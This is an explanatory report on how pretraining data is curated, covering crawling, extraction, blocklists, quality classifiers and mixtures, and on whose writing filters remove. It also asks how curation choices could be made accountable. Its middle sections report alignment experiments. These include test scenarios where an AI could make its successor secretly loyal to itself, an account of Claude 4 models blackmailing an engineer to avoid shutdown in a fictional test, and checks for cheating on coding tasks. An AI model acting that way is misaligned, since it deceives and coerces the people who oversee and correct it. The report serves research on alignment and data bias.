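# Who decides the values built into pretraining data, and how that choice could be made accountable

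## What is pretraining data, and where does someone choose what goes in?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Pretraining data is the text from which it first learns to do this. Most of it is web pages, and the rest includes academic papers, computer code and reference works. Developers, the organisations that train models, measure this data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The amount used has grown fast. BERT, a 2018 Google model, learned from about 3 billion tokens, according to *Data, Data, and Data*, a Stanford lecture by Held, who worked on pretraining data at Meta. The model in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) learned from 20.7 trillion.

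No team can read all of the pretraining data, so people write programs to choose what goes in. Curation means deciding which sources to include, which filters will remove documents, how much weight to give each source, and what synthetic text (text that another model wrote) to add.

### How a model learns from text

During training, a computer gives the model the opening of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually comes next would have received a slightly higher probability. After trillions of these corrections, the model predicts well, which it can do only because it has picked up grammar, facts, and a good deal about who usually says what about whom.

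Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, put curation into this picture with a formula. In simplified form, training searches for the parameters θ that make

Σ qᵢ · ℓᵢ(θ)

as small as possible, where ℓᵢ(θ) is the model's prediction error on document i and qᵢ is that document's share of the training. The developer sets the q's. Filtering a document out means setting its q to zero, and repeating a document means raising its q. For Xu and colleagues, the best q's are those that give the finished model the lowest error on some target, such as a set of test questions. Somebody has to pick the target, though, and the mathematics only starts once they have.

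Language models are trained in stages. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released its weights, data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtraining on 100 billion tokens chosen more carefully, with much more mathematics, code and question-answering, and then a short stage on very long documents. The resulting model can continue any text but isn't yet much of an assistant. Post-training makes it one, using example answers, preferences between answers, and rewards. The stages aren't strictly separate, since the Olmo team put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare for post-training. For the larger of the two Olmo models, everything before post-training took about 47 of the 56 days of training.

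### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a village clinic posts a page on breastfeeding, with paragraphs of advice, a bulleted list and a table of feeding times. The page has to get through several steps before a model learns from it. The steps below roughly follow the order of the Olmo 3 pipeline; other developers use a different order.

Before a web page can be included, a crawler has to find it. Developers commonly start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive whose crawler works outward from a seed set of websites. The Olmo team took 104 of its snapshots, from 2013 to the end of 2024, which gave them 252.6 billion documents. Someone chose the seeds, the end date, and whether to respect robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner can tell crawlers to keep out. The usual reasons for such choices are coverage and cost, but the choices also determine whether an owner's refusal is respected,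 and they favour material that people have put on the open web over material they haven't.

Next, a program strips the page's HTML code down to plain text. Developers have mostly picked an extractor for its speed or for how much text it yields. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three popular extractors on the same pages and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one. Average scores on standard language tests hardly changed, which probably explains why so few people had looked. But the extractor jusText generally deletes tables, and a model trained on its output scored 1.6 on a test of questions about tables, compared with 11.9 for resiliparse, the extractor the Olmo team used. So the clinic's feeding times may vanish before any filter runs. *PACE* (2026), a paper on automating extraction,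 concludes that the step isn't neutral. It involves a judgement about which parts of a page are content, even if nobody made that judgement deliberately.

The next filters take little computation. A blocklist removes pages by address or by vocabulary, mainly to keep out pornography and spam. The Olmo team dropped any page whose address contained a banned word or part of a word, taking the banned terms from two earlier corpora, FineWeb and RefinedWeb. C4, a 2019 Google corpus whose rules many later projects reuse, also excludes pages whose text contains a word on its list of bad words. Whoever writes such a list decides which words make a page unfit, and the list could wrongly exclude a page on breastfeeding. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) left out the C4 word list and cleaned pages line by line instead. They kept more text and got better test scores than with a version that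 used the list, but they changed several things at once, so the effect of the list alone is unclear.

Rule-based checks filter text by its form, such as its length. One widely copied set, from DeepMind's Gopher model, keeps documents of 50 to 100,000 words with an average word length of 3 to 10 characters. The Olmo pipeline also drops documents with fewer than five sentences. Developers use these rules to remove menus, error pages and shopping carts from the raw crawl, most of which Held describes as "garbage (or worse)". Xu and colleagues note that such rules are transparent and take little compute, but capture only surface properties. The rules are based on the assumption that worthwhile writing is continuous prose of a certain length, which bulleted advice and short poems don't fit well.

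Ettinger and colleagues give the toll of each filter up to this point, as a share of the documents they started with:

| Filter in the Olmo 3 web pipeline | Share of original documents removed |
|---|---|
| Blocklist of web addresses | 1% |
| Too short or too long | 40% |
| Too few letters and digits | 22% |
| Too much internal repetition | 13% |
| Boilerplate and number-heavy lines | 3% |
| Not in English | 2% |
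| Too many questionable sentences | 4% |

The Olmo team's language filter kept a page only if a classifier scored it at 0.65 or more for English, while *JoyAI-LLM Flash* kept English and Chinese. A developer with a fixed budget gets a better English model by spending it on English, but this is also a decision about whom the model is for. The 2% in the table understates how much that decision excludes. When Gowtham and colleagues extracted 279.5 billion tokens from part of a 2025 crawl, only 54 billion, about a fifth, were English. Olmo's language check ran late in the sequence to save computing time, so earlier filters had presumably already removed most non-English pages on other grounds, and those removals appear in the table under the earlier filters.

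Removing duplicates cut the remaining documents from about 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. The technical case for this is strong, because a model learns more per token from text it hasn't already seen many times. Still, Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that frequent copying is weak evidence of quality, and deduplication removes that evidence. If two hundred clinics had posted the same leaflet, the corpus would now hold one copy. The developer later repeats some documents, but only those it selects using its own scores.

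Those scores come from a quality classifier, a small model that rates documents by how closely they resemble text its developers chose as good. Developers have made very different choices. According to Held, OpenAI used pages that Reddit users had linked to with at least three upvotes for GPT-2, then trained a classifier to find similar pages for GPT-3. The Olmo team's good examples were answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, synthetic assistant answers, and logs of chatbot conversations, which it contrasted with ordinary web text. A high score therefore means roughly that a page reads like a helpful chatbot answer, which the clinic's page may or may not do. Within each topic, the team discarded the lowest-scoring 40% and repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues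 (2026) single out the definition of quality filters as a place where developers' values enter a model unstated.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), models with at least 330 million parameters did better on unfiltered text than on text from any of five quality filters, provided they trained for long enough. The experiments drew on at most 10 billion tokens, a small fraction of a real corpus, so the result may not carry over. If it does, quality filtering saves computing time but isn't necessary, and developers have more freedom over what to remove than the usual efficiency argument for filtering suggests.

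Many pipelines also score pages for toxicity or for "sensitive" content, to reduce abuse in the training data and in the model's output. Someone has to decide what counts as toxic or sensitive and set a threshold, and a crude scorer can mistake testimony about abuse for abuse. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on a family of Portuguese models, sets apart every document that scored above 3 for toxicity, which came to 2.9 million documents, against 372 million in the main corpus. The scores remain attached to the documents, so others can apply a different threshold.

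Developers then choose how much of the surviving web text to include alongside other sources. The Olmo team sorted the web text into 24 topics and trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, to estimate which mixture would give the lowest average error on a suite of tests. The test suite is the target in the formula above, and Ettinger and colleagues had chosen tests that prioritise science, medicine, mathematics and code. The resulting mixture gave a much larger share to science and software pages, and code went from 1.5% of the available tokens to 6.9% of the training mix. Suites that stressed other skills produced other mixtures. The share given to pages on breastfeeding therefore depends on whether pages about health help very small models pass these tests.

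The final training mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those at the start. Most of the documents removed were duplicates or junk, so the 99% reduction overstates how much of what people wrote the model missed. But it is hard to work out from the totals what share was removed for more debatable reasons.

Developers add synthetic text mostly in midtraining, usually because there isn't enough natural text of the kind they want. Judging by the labels in the Olmo source list, more than half of the 100 billion midtraining tokens are synthetic. For one dataset, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned posts from parts of Reddit that the team considered academically relevant into multiple-choice questions. For another, the team had Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrite mathematical web pages. A similar dataset already existed, but Meta's Llama had written it, and Llama's licence would have required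 the team to put "Llama" in their own model's name. A licence term therefore determined whose model wrote the text, which may carry that model's habits.

### Values and accountability

In this report, a model's values are its stable tendencies to favour some viewpoints, people or actions over others. A tendency is stable if it persists across many questions and many ways of asking them, so one rude answer isn't a value. A model can have values in this sense without wanting or believing anything.

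Mark Bovens wanted a way to establish whether the European Union lacked accountability, so in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* he defined it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Courts and parliamentary committees are familiar forums. In pretraining data curation, the actor is the developer, but it is much less obvious who the forum would be.

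An unexplained filter fails at the first of these four parts, which leaves little basis for the other three. Suppose the blocklist removes the clinic's page. Nobody notifies the clinic, and the finished model shows no visible sign that the page is missing. Ziems and colleagues observe that many people whose writing enters a corpus don't know it is there. People whose writing a filter removed are no better informed. Unless the developer publishes the rule and a reason for it, a forum has nothing to question or judge.

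The Olmo team's treatment of personal information in PDFs is one example of an explained choice. The team asked whether a document was of a type intended for public dissemination. Under that rule, a conference paper with its authors' names and employers stays in, but a bank statement with the same details does not. The filter removed 4.9% of the PDFs that had reached it. Because the rule and the reason for it are both public, an outsider can dispute the rule or argue that the team applied it badly. For the web-address blocklist, Ettinger and colleagues name the two earlier corpora from which the banned terms came. The clinic could use this to find out which list the word that blocked its page came from, but not why the word was on that list.

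## Do those choices change the values of the finished model?

An unexplained blocklist matters less if the finished model gets its values from post-training. On this view, pretraining supplies language and knowledge, and post-training settles how the model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) notes that research on making models behave well has concentrated on post-training, and so has treated the pretrained model as a fairly neutral starting point. If the pretrained model is that neutral, anyone questioning a developer about its model's values can ignore the web crawl and ask for the post-training data.

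The opposing view is that pretraining leaves dispositions that post-training adjusts but doesn't replace. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) give the reasoning in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. A passage is easier to predict if you can tell what sort of person wrote it, so during pretraining a model learns to infer a writer's traits and values from the text so far and continue in the same vein. Minder and colleagues call such a set of traits a persona. On this account, post-training makes an assistant by blending personas the model can already produce, and the assistant takes on their values.

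Writing about AI is a convenient test case. The web has a lot of it, and much of it describes machines that deceive their makers or refuse to be switched off. A model trained on this writing and told that it is an AI assistant might behave the same way. Researchers call behaviour "misaligned" when it goes against what developers and users intend, and they call this suspected loop "self-fulfilling misalignment".

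Both views could be partly right. What needs measuring is how much of a difference in the corpus is left after post-training.

### An experiment that varied the pretraining data

Tice and colleagues trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The first model got this data unchanged. For the second, the team removed discussion of AI with a blocklist, which caught any document that mentioned "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or that combined a word such as "robot" with a word such as "dangerous". The blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the team made up the loss by repeating other documents. The third and fourth models got the same data as the first, plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The AI misbehaved in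 the third model's documents and behaved well in the fourth's. The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots, and they explained why the AI had not done the opposite.

The team tested the models on 4,174 questions that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had written from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The team built the synthetic documents around 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. It wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. All four models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

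The table gives the share of questions on which each model picked the misaligned action. For the last column, the team added a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) telling the model that it was helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining data | Before post-training | Before post-training, held-back questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
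| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The first and last rows are the main evidence for lasting dispositions. Two models with identical post-training ended up 25 points apart because of 1% of their pretraining text. The drop from 40% to 6% on the held-back questions also makes it unlikely that the model had memorised the right answer to each scenario, although those questions cover the same general risks.

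However, a model that guessed at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model, at 45%, had hardly any tendency either way. The documents about well-behaved AI gave it a tendency it had mostly lacked.

The second row is closest to ordinary curation. A crude blocklist shifted the model's choices by 14 points before post-training and by about 6 after it. The team was trying to change the model's behaviour, but a developer that blocked the same words for an unrelated reason would presumably have caused the same shift.

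In the third row, the model trained with extra documents about misbehaving AI finished at 21%, well below the 34% of the model without them, so a model does not seem to simply copy what it reads. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target, as earlier research had found with toxic text. But when they added the misbehaviour documents only in midtraining, or only in a short stage after it, the post-trained models scored 42% and 43%, worse than the baseline. These late versions used about a tenth as much synthetic text. The same sort of document therefore made the finished model better or worse depending on when it was added and perhaps on how much of it there was, and Tice and colleagues say they lack a clear explanation. An outsider who found many stories about murderous computers in the corpus could not tell from that alone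 whether they would make the model's behaviour better or worse.

Adding documents about well-behaved AI late in training worked in the expected direction. When the team added them only during the last 1% of training before post-training, the finished model again scored 9%, so about 500 million tokens had the same effect on the score as 5.5 billion. If this holds more widely, the text that matters most for a model's values might be a very small part of the corpus, and a description that listed only the largest sources would leave it out.

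These numbers are limited evidence of stable values. The team varied the wording and the order of the options, so the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. But every question was a two-way choice about AI conduct, and the training documents described the same kinds of choice. On a standard test of the "Big Five" personality traits, the pretrained models hardly differed. They differed somewhat on darker traits such as Machiavellianism, and post-training removed most of that difference. The team also tried adding fiction with kind and reliable AI characters, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, but this had much less effect than documents that matched the test scenarios. A developer that wanted a generally decent model couldn't count on getting one this way.

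The experiment also used fairly weak post-training. Its safety examples were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests from users, whereas the test was about deception and power-seeking by the AI, and the team left out the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that commercial developers use heavily. Two ready-made models from the Allen Institute, Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters, were trained without any such documents and scored 8% and 13% on the same questions. The reason is unclear because they differ from the experimental models in many ways (Olmo 3 had roughly ten times as much pretraining), but a developer can evidently get a low score by other means. Finally, the team trained each model only once, at about $35,000 a run, so nobody knows how much the figures would change with a different random start.

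### What later training keeps

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) appears to support the opposite position. The researchers put 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, to Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 models (3 to 8 billion parameters) at intervals during post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

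Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, changed the models' stances quickly. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of training. On Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, the same model barely became more neutral, but its support for immigration rose by 15 points. The next stage, training on pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed little. Bhatia and colleagues traced this to the standard datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stance. When they built pairs whose answers took different stances, this stage could change the model's stance too.

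Bhatia and colleagues never varied the pretraining data, so their results are compatible with those of Tice and colleagues. They started from finished base models and say in a footnote that they leave pretraining to future work. Their results show that fine-tuning can change a model's stances a lot, but not that models with different pretraining would end up with the same stances. Llama and Qwen learned from different corpora and both gave mostly neutral answers on immigration after fine-tuning on WildChat, but this is only a hint that they would, because the two families also differ in other ways. The two studies also cover different subjects. A model's opinion on immigration may be easier to overwrite than its picture of what an AI does when someone tries to shut it down, a topic that ordinary chat data contains little about.

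Minder and colleagues varied both stages. They wrote a constitution, a document setting out norms for the model, and had a Qwen model write first-person reflections in line with it. They inserted these reflections into about a tenth of the pretraining documents, which included all those a classifier had rated harmful and an equal quantity of harmless ones. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a percent of the training text. The team then trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, with reflections from the start, only at the end, or not at all, and gave all of them the same post-training.

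The model trained with reflections from the start chose the risky action about 18 points less often than the ordinary model on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. The model trained on reflections only at the end did no better than the ordinary one. The team also ranked the values that each model's choices favoured. Truthfulness and justice came first for the early-reflection models, while learning and creativity came first for all the others. One of those others had learned nothing from the harmful documents, which is roughly the effect of a conventional toxicity filter, and its priorities were similar to the ordinary model's. Varying the share of safety examples in post-training from zero to 60% had little effect on any of these results.

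But the advantage on the dilemmas depended on post-training with example answers in the voice of the persona from pretraining. With the original answers from the source datasets, the pretrained values mostly did not show up in the dilemmas. This is hard to reconcile with either position in its simple form, since the values came from pretraining but needed the right post-training to appear. A related paper, *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), added training on synthetic documents about desired behaviour between the two stages, and found that these documents can affect how a model generalises from its later alignment training.

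Minder and colleagues also disagree with Tice and colleagues about timing. Minder's team found that late reflections worked at least as well as early ones for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), but less well for values. Tice and colleagues got most of their effect from late documents. The two teams used different documents and tests, and neither has tried the other's, so a developer can't yet tell from this work whether the early corpus or the last few billion tokens deserves more scrutiny.

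A small experiment on animal welfare shows how quickly later training can erase a value. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose compassion for animals because developers rarely train for it, so other training was less likely to interfere. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with concern for animals, and another on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs with the same message. Both copies then answered 26 questions on subjects such as farming and wildlife management, and another model graded the answers. The copy trained on documents scored 77%, and the copy trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 40%.

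Then they gave both copies ordinary instruction training that had nothing to do with animals. After 2,500 examples the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant. Real post-training uses far more examples, yet Tice and colleagues still found a gap after training on over two million conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect the order of training explains the conflict, because they added their documents to a model that had already been through instruction training, while Tice and colleagues started from base models. The two studies also differ enormously in the amount of text they used. The comparison between documents (77%) and question-and-answer pairs (40%) is uneven too, since the documents gave the model about 5.1 million relevant tokens to learn from and the pairs only 0.19 million.

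Brazilek and Tidmarsh used three different models to generate documents from identical templates. As a side result, they found that training on text from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, against 38.4% for text from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for text from xAI's Grok 4 Fast. They trained only one model per generator, so the gaps may partly be noise. Even so, the result suggests that the Olmo team may have influenced their model's values when they chose Qwen over Llama to write synthetic text because of a licence term.

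These experiments all tested for differences in how models behave, but Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, looked for a difference that ordinary tests would miss. They made six copies of a partly trained Olmo 2 model with 1 billion parameters and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a single source: generic web text, web text from another filter, mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about norms and AI governance, or "safety text", in which harmful requests and unsafe draft replies come with critiques. After identical instruction training, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often.

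Lu and colleagues next gave the copies identical training on preference pairs meant to make them more helpful, which tends to reduce refusals. The refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points in the copy previously trained on web text and by 24 in the one trained on safety text. When they instead rewarded these two copies for solving arithmetic problems, the rates fell by 17 and 6 points. Training on writing about norms did not consistently protect against these losses, even though that writing contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text did. Copies trained on safety text and then web text lost far more of their refusals than copies trained on the same material in the reverse order.

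The protected model also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the models' output was. The result is still a problem for anyone who hopes to hold developers to account by testing models alone, because two models can pass the same tests at one stage and then respond differently to the next round of training, for reasons that can be found only in the data. Lu and colleagues conclude that developers should report what a model was last trained on along with its scores.

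### Larger models and commercial practice

At least one frontier developer says it shapes its models' values with pretraining-style text. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it wrote that it uses the document at various stages of training and that Claude uses it to produce synthetic training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who live up to it. This training comes after the main pretraining and before the model learns to chat, so it is close to what other developers call midtraining. Anthropic has applied the paper's techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

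In a fictional test, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the safety training, which was almost entirely chat, had not covered situations where the model acts on its own, and that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one such test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on constitutional documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

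The same paper contains good evidence for post-training. Training on just 3 million tokens of chat transcripts, in which the model advises users on ethical dilemmas, cut misbehaviour on three such tests from 22% to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues treat the two methods as complementary and say their gains add up.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. It tested the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a model the size of o4-mini, a small commercial reasoning model from 2025. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, a second on the same amount about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in reasoning, mathematics and code, but omitted safety training because it might have obscured the effect.

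On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three copies came out in the expected order, though closer together and with better scores overall. The order disappeared in ordinary chat, where the two copies trained on text about AI mostly scored alike, and at least as well as the third. The copy trained on text about misbehaving AI did best on a test of concern for human well-being. On agentic tasks, such as impossible coding problems that test whether the model cheats, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly. If a value should persist however the question is asked, this model learned a way of answering one kind of question from the documents, not a value. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment, however the AI in it behaves, may make the subject more salient to a model.

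Anthropic's documents explain principles and reasons, while those in OpenAI's trial describe particular scenarios. Anthropic also followed its documents with training for harmlessness, which OpenAI deliberately left out. If Minder and colleagues are right that pretrained values need matching post-training to appear, that difference might account for much of the disagreement. No one has run the experiment that would separate the effect of the documents from the effect of the later training.

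In the small-model studies, one effect grew with scale and another shrank. Minder and colleagues found that the advantage of early over late reflections on the moral dilemmas grew from about 4 points, for a model of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, to 19 points for the larger model. If they had tested only the smaller model, they would have concluded that early reflections made little difference to these choices. Lu and colleagues found that the protection from 500 million tokens of safety text fell from 9 points, when the model had already been trained on 49 billion tokens, to 3 points at 504 billion and half a point at 4 trillion. To get the same protection, a frontier developer would presumably need to add a similar proportion of safety text, roughly 0.1% to 1%, or at least 20 billion tokens for a corpus of 20 trillion. Developers already generate synthetic text on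 that scale, so the quantity is no obstacle.

For models of up to about 8 billion parameters, there is good experimental evidence that pretraining data can change values, and that the change can survive post-training when the two stages are compatible. It is not known whether the main corpus has this effect in the largest models. OpenAI and Anthropic both added documents to models that had already finished pretraining, and neither compared large models pretrained on different web text. Most of these experiments added text written to change behaviour, and the filters they tested targeted discussion of AI or harmful content. None measured, at any model size, how a quality classifier, a language filter or a mixture weight affects the way a model treats different groups of people.

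## Whose writing do the filters remove?

The experiments on finished models don't show how ordinary filters affect a model's treatment of different groups of people. Several research teams have studied an earlier step, the filtering itself, by running common filters over text whose authors or subjects they knew something about and comparing how much of each group's text got through.

### From good examples to a rule

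A quality classifier learns to distinguish good examples from ordinary web pages, often using only the words and short phrases in them. It then gives each new page a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the page came from the good examples. The procedure does not measure whether a page is accurate or useful.

OpenAI described its version in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Its good pile included Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, the Reddit-linked pages from GPT-2. OpenAI did not use a fixed pass mark. It held a lottery in which pages with higher scores had better odds. For a page with score s, the program drew a random number X from a Pareto distribution, which gives mostly small numbers and now and then a large one. It kept the page if

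X > 1 − s

OpenAI drew these numbers with a function from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. The function uses a version of the Pareto distribution that starts at zero, for which the probability that a draw exceeds x is (1 + x)^−α. The number α controls how rare large draws are, and OpenAI set it to 9. Putting 1 − s in place of x gives the page's chance of survival:

P(keep) = (2 − s)^−9

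| Score | Chance that the page stays in |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% |

A page that scored 0.9 was therefore about 137 times as likely to enter GPT-3's training data as one that scored 0.1. OpenAI chose the value 9 to match the scores its classifier gave to WebText, while letting in a few pages of other kinds. It reported that this random selection improved the model's predictions on a range of other text.

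Other teams used the same rule with a different α. For *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, the team trained its own classifier and found that α = 9 would keep 6% of its Common Crawl pages, α = 3 would keep 24%, and α = 1 would keep 59%. It chose 3 because that left about as much text as it needed. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Leo Gao then trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of text filtered at different strengths, and found that filtering too strictly made the models worse at standard tasks.

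More recent developers have also changed the examples of good writing used to train these classifiers. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared many ways of scoring pages, including a classifier trained with an approximation of GPT-3's good examples. It chose a classifier whose good examples were instructions paired with answers, and posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and kept the top-scoring 10% of documents. *Dolma* (2024) rejected a quality classifier in favor of rules about form, such as a requirement that paragraphs end in punctuation. It reports the surprising finding that these rules seemed to pick up different properties of a page than a model-based filter does.

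### What one list of bad words removed

A blocklist filter needs only a list of words, not examples of good writing. C4, Google's 2019 corpus, used a list originally written to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, and that list includes the word "sex". In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version that had been through every filter except the blocklist.

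The blocklist reduced C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, because the removed documents averaged some 1,400 tokens, over three times the average for those that stayed. A single listed word is enough to remove a document, and long documents are more likely to contain one.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a random 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine and health, or law and politics, and could plausibly have included a clinic's page on breastfeeding. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged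 22% and 36% respectively to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

A statistical model assigned each document to its most likely variety of English. Other researchers had trained the model on 60 million tweets and US census data for the places the tweets came from. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English.

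After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4. The removal rate implies that it had made up only about 0.11% before. The list made the dialect scarcer, but most of the scarcity must have come from the crawl and the earlier filters, or from errors in the dialect labels.

Dodge and colleagues also looked for signs of the corpus's influence in a trained model. They tested UnifiedQA, whose underlying model was trained on C4, with 294,000 questions that required a choice between two ethnic groups, such as which of two people was a bad driver. The model associated Jewish people with good things more than it did most other groups, and Arab people with bad things more than it did most others. In C4, 73.2% of the sentiment-bearing words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in the corpus's *New York Times* articles and absent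 in its Al Jazeera articles. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation, and it concerns text that the filters kept. But it suggests that the choice of sources could affect which groups a model associates with good or bad things.

### Subject matter, wealth and place

Quality classifiers are harder to audit than word lists because web pages rarely come with reliable information about their authors. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by using student journalism. They collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools and used each school's postcode to look up information about its area. They then rebuilt the GPT-3 classifier from OpenAI's description, with public substitutes for the original text, and scored every article.

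For 968 of the schools, the team estimated how the average score varied with each characteristic, holding the others constant. Schools in entirely rural counties scored about 7 points lower on a 100-point scale than schools in entirely urban counties. A doubling of local home values was associated with a 1-point higher score, as was a 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, which a simple preference for privilege would not explain. Together, all these characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

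The effects are modest, but OpenAI's lottery would have magnified them. An article that scores 0.30 has a 0.84% chance of being kept. If it scores 7 points lower, at 0.23, the chance falls by nearly a third, to 0.59%. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI's own classifier may have scored the articles differently.

Subject matter made a much bigger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower. By the same formula, an article that scores 0.65 is about eight times as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.30, a gap of 35 points.

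The classifier's scores had little to do with other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. In 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks and depended far more on which question the candidate had answered. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored nearly 70 points above essays on whether to travel in a group, a question that invites personal stories. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below amateur fan fiction.

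Two years later, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on a much broader sample in *AboutMe*. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted the owners' stated interests, occupations and locations. They then ran the filters on another page from each site. For the classifiers, they recorded which occupations were most common in the top-scoring tenth and the bottom-scoring tenth. If occupation made no difference, every figure in this table would be about 10%.

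| The classifier's good examples | Most often in the top tenth | Most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit (as for GPT-3) | Correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
| Pages linked on Reddit | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
| Wikipedia | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |

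Rules about form had uneven effects too. The rules DeepMind used for its Gopher model removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. Lucy and colleagues read some pages from heavily filtered subjects and found many product names and specifications. Those pages had probably relied on pictures. Avoiding quality classifiers, as the Dolma team did, therefore doesn't prevent a developer from favouring some subjects over others.

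Language filters removed pages from Asia at the highest rate. One common language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page whose owner was from Eastern Asia as one whose owner was from Northern Europe, although every page in the sample had already passed a looser test for English. Some of these pages contained names of people, products or places that the detector did not treat as English. Others gave the same content in several languages. Asian pages still scored lower when the researchers compared pages on the same subject.

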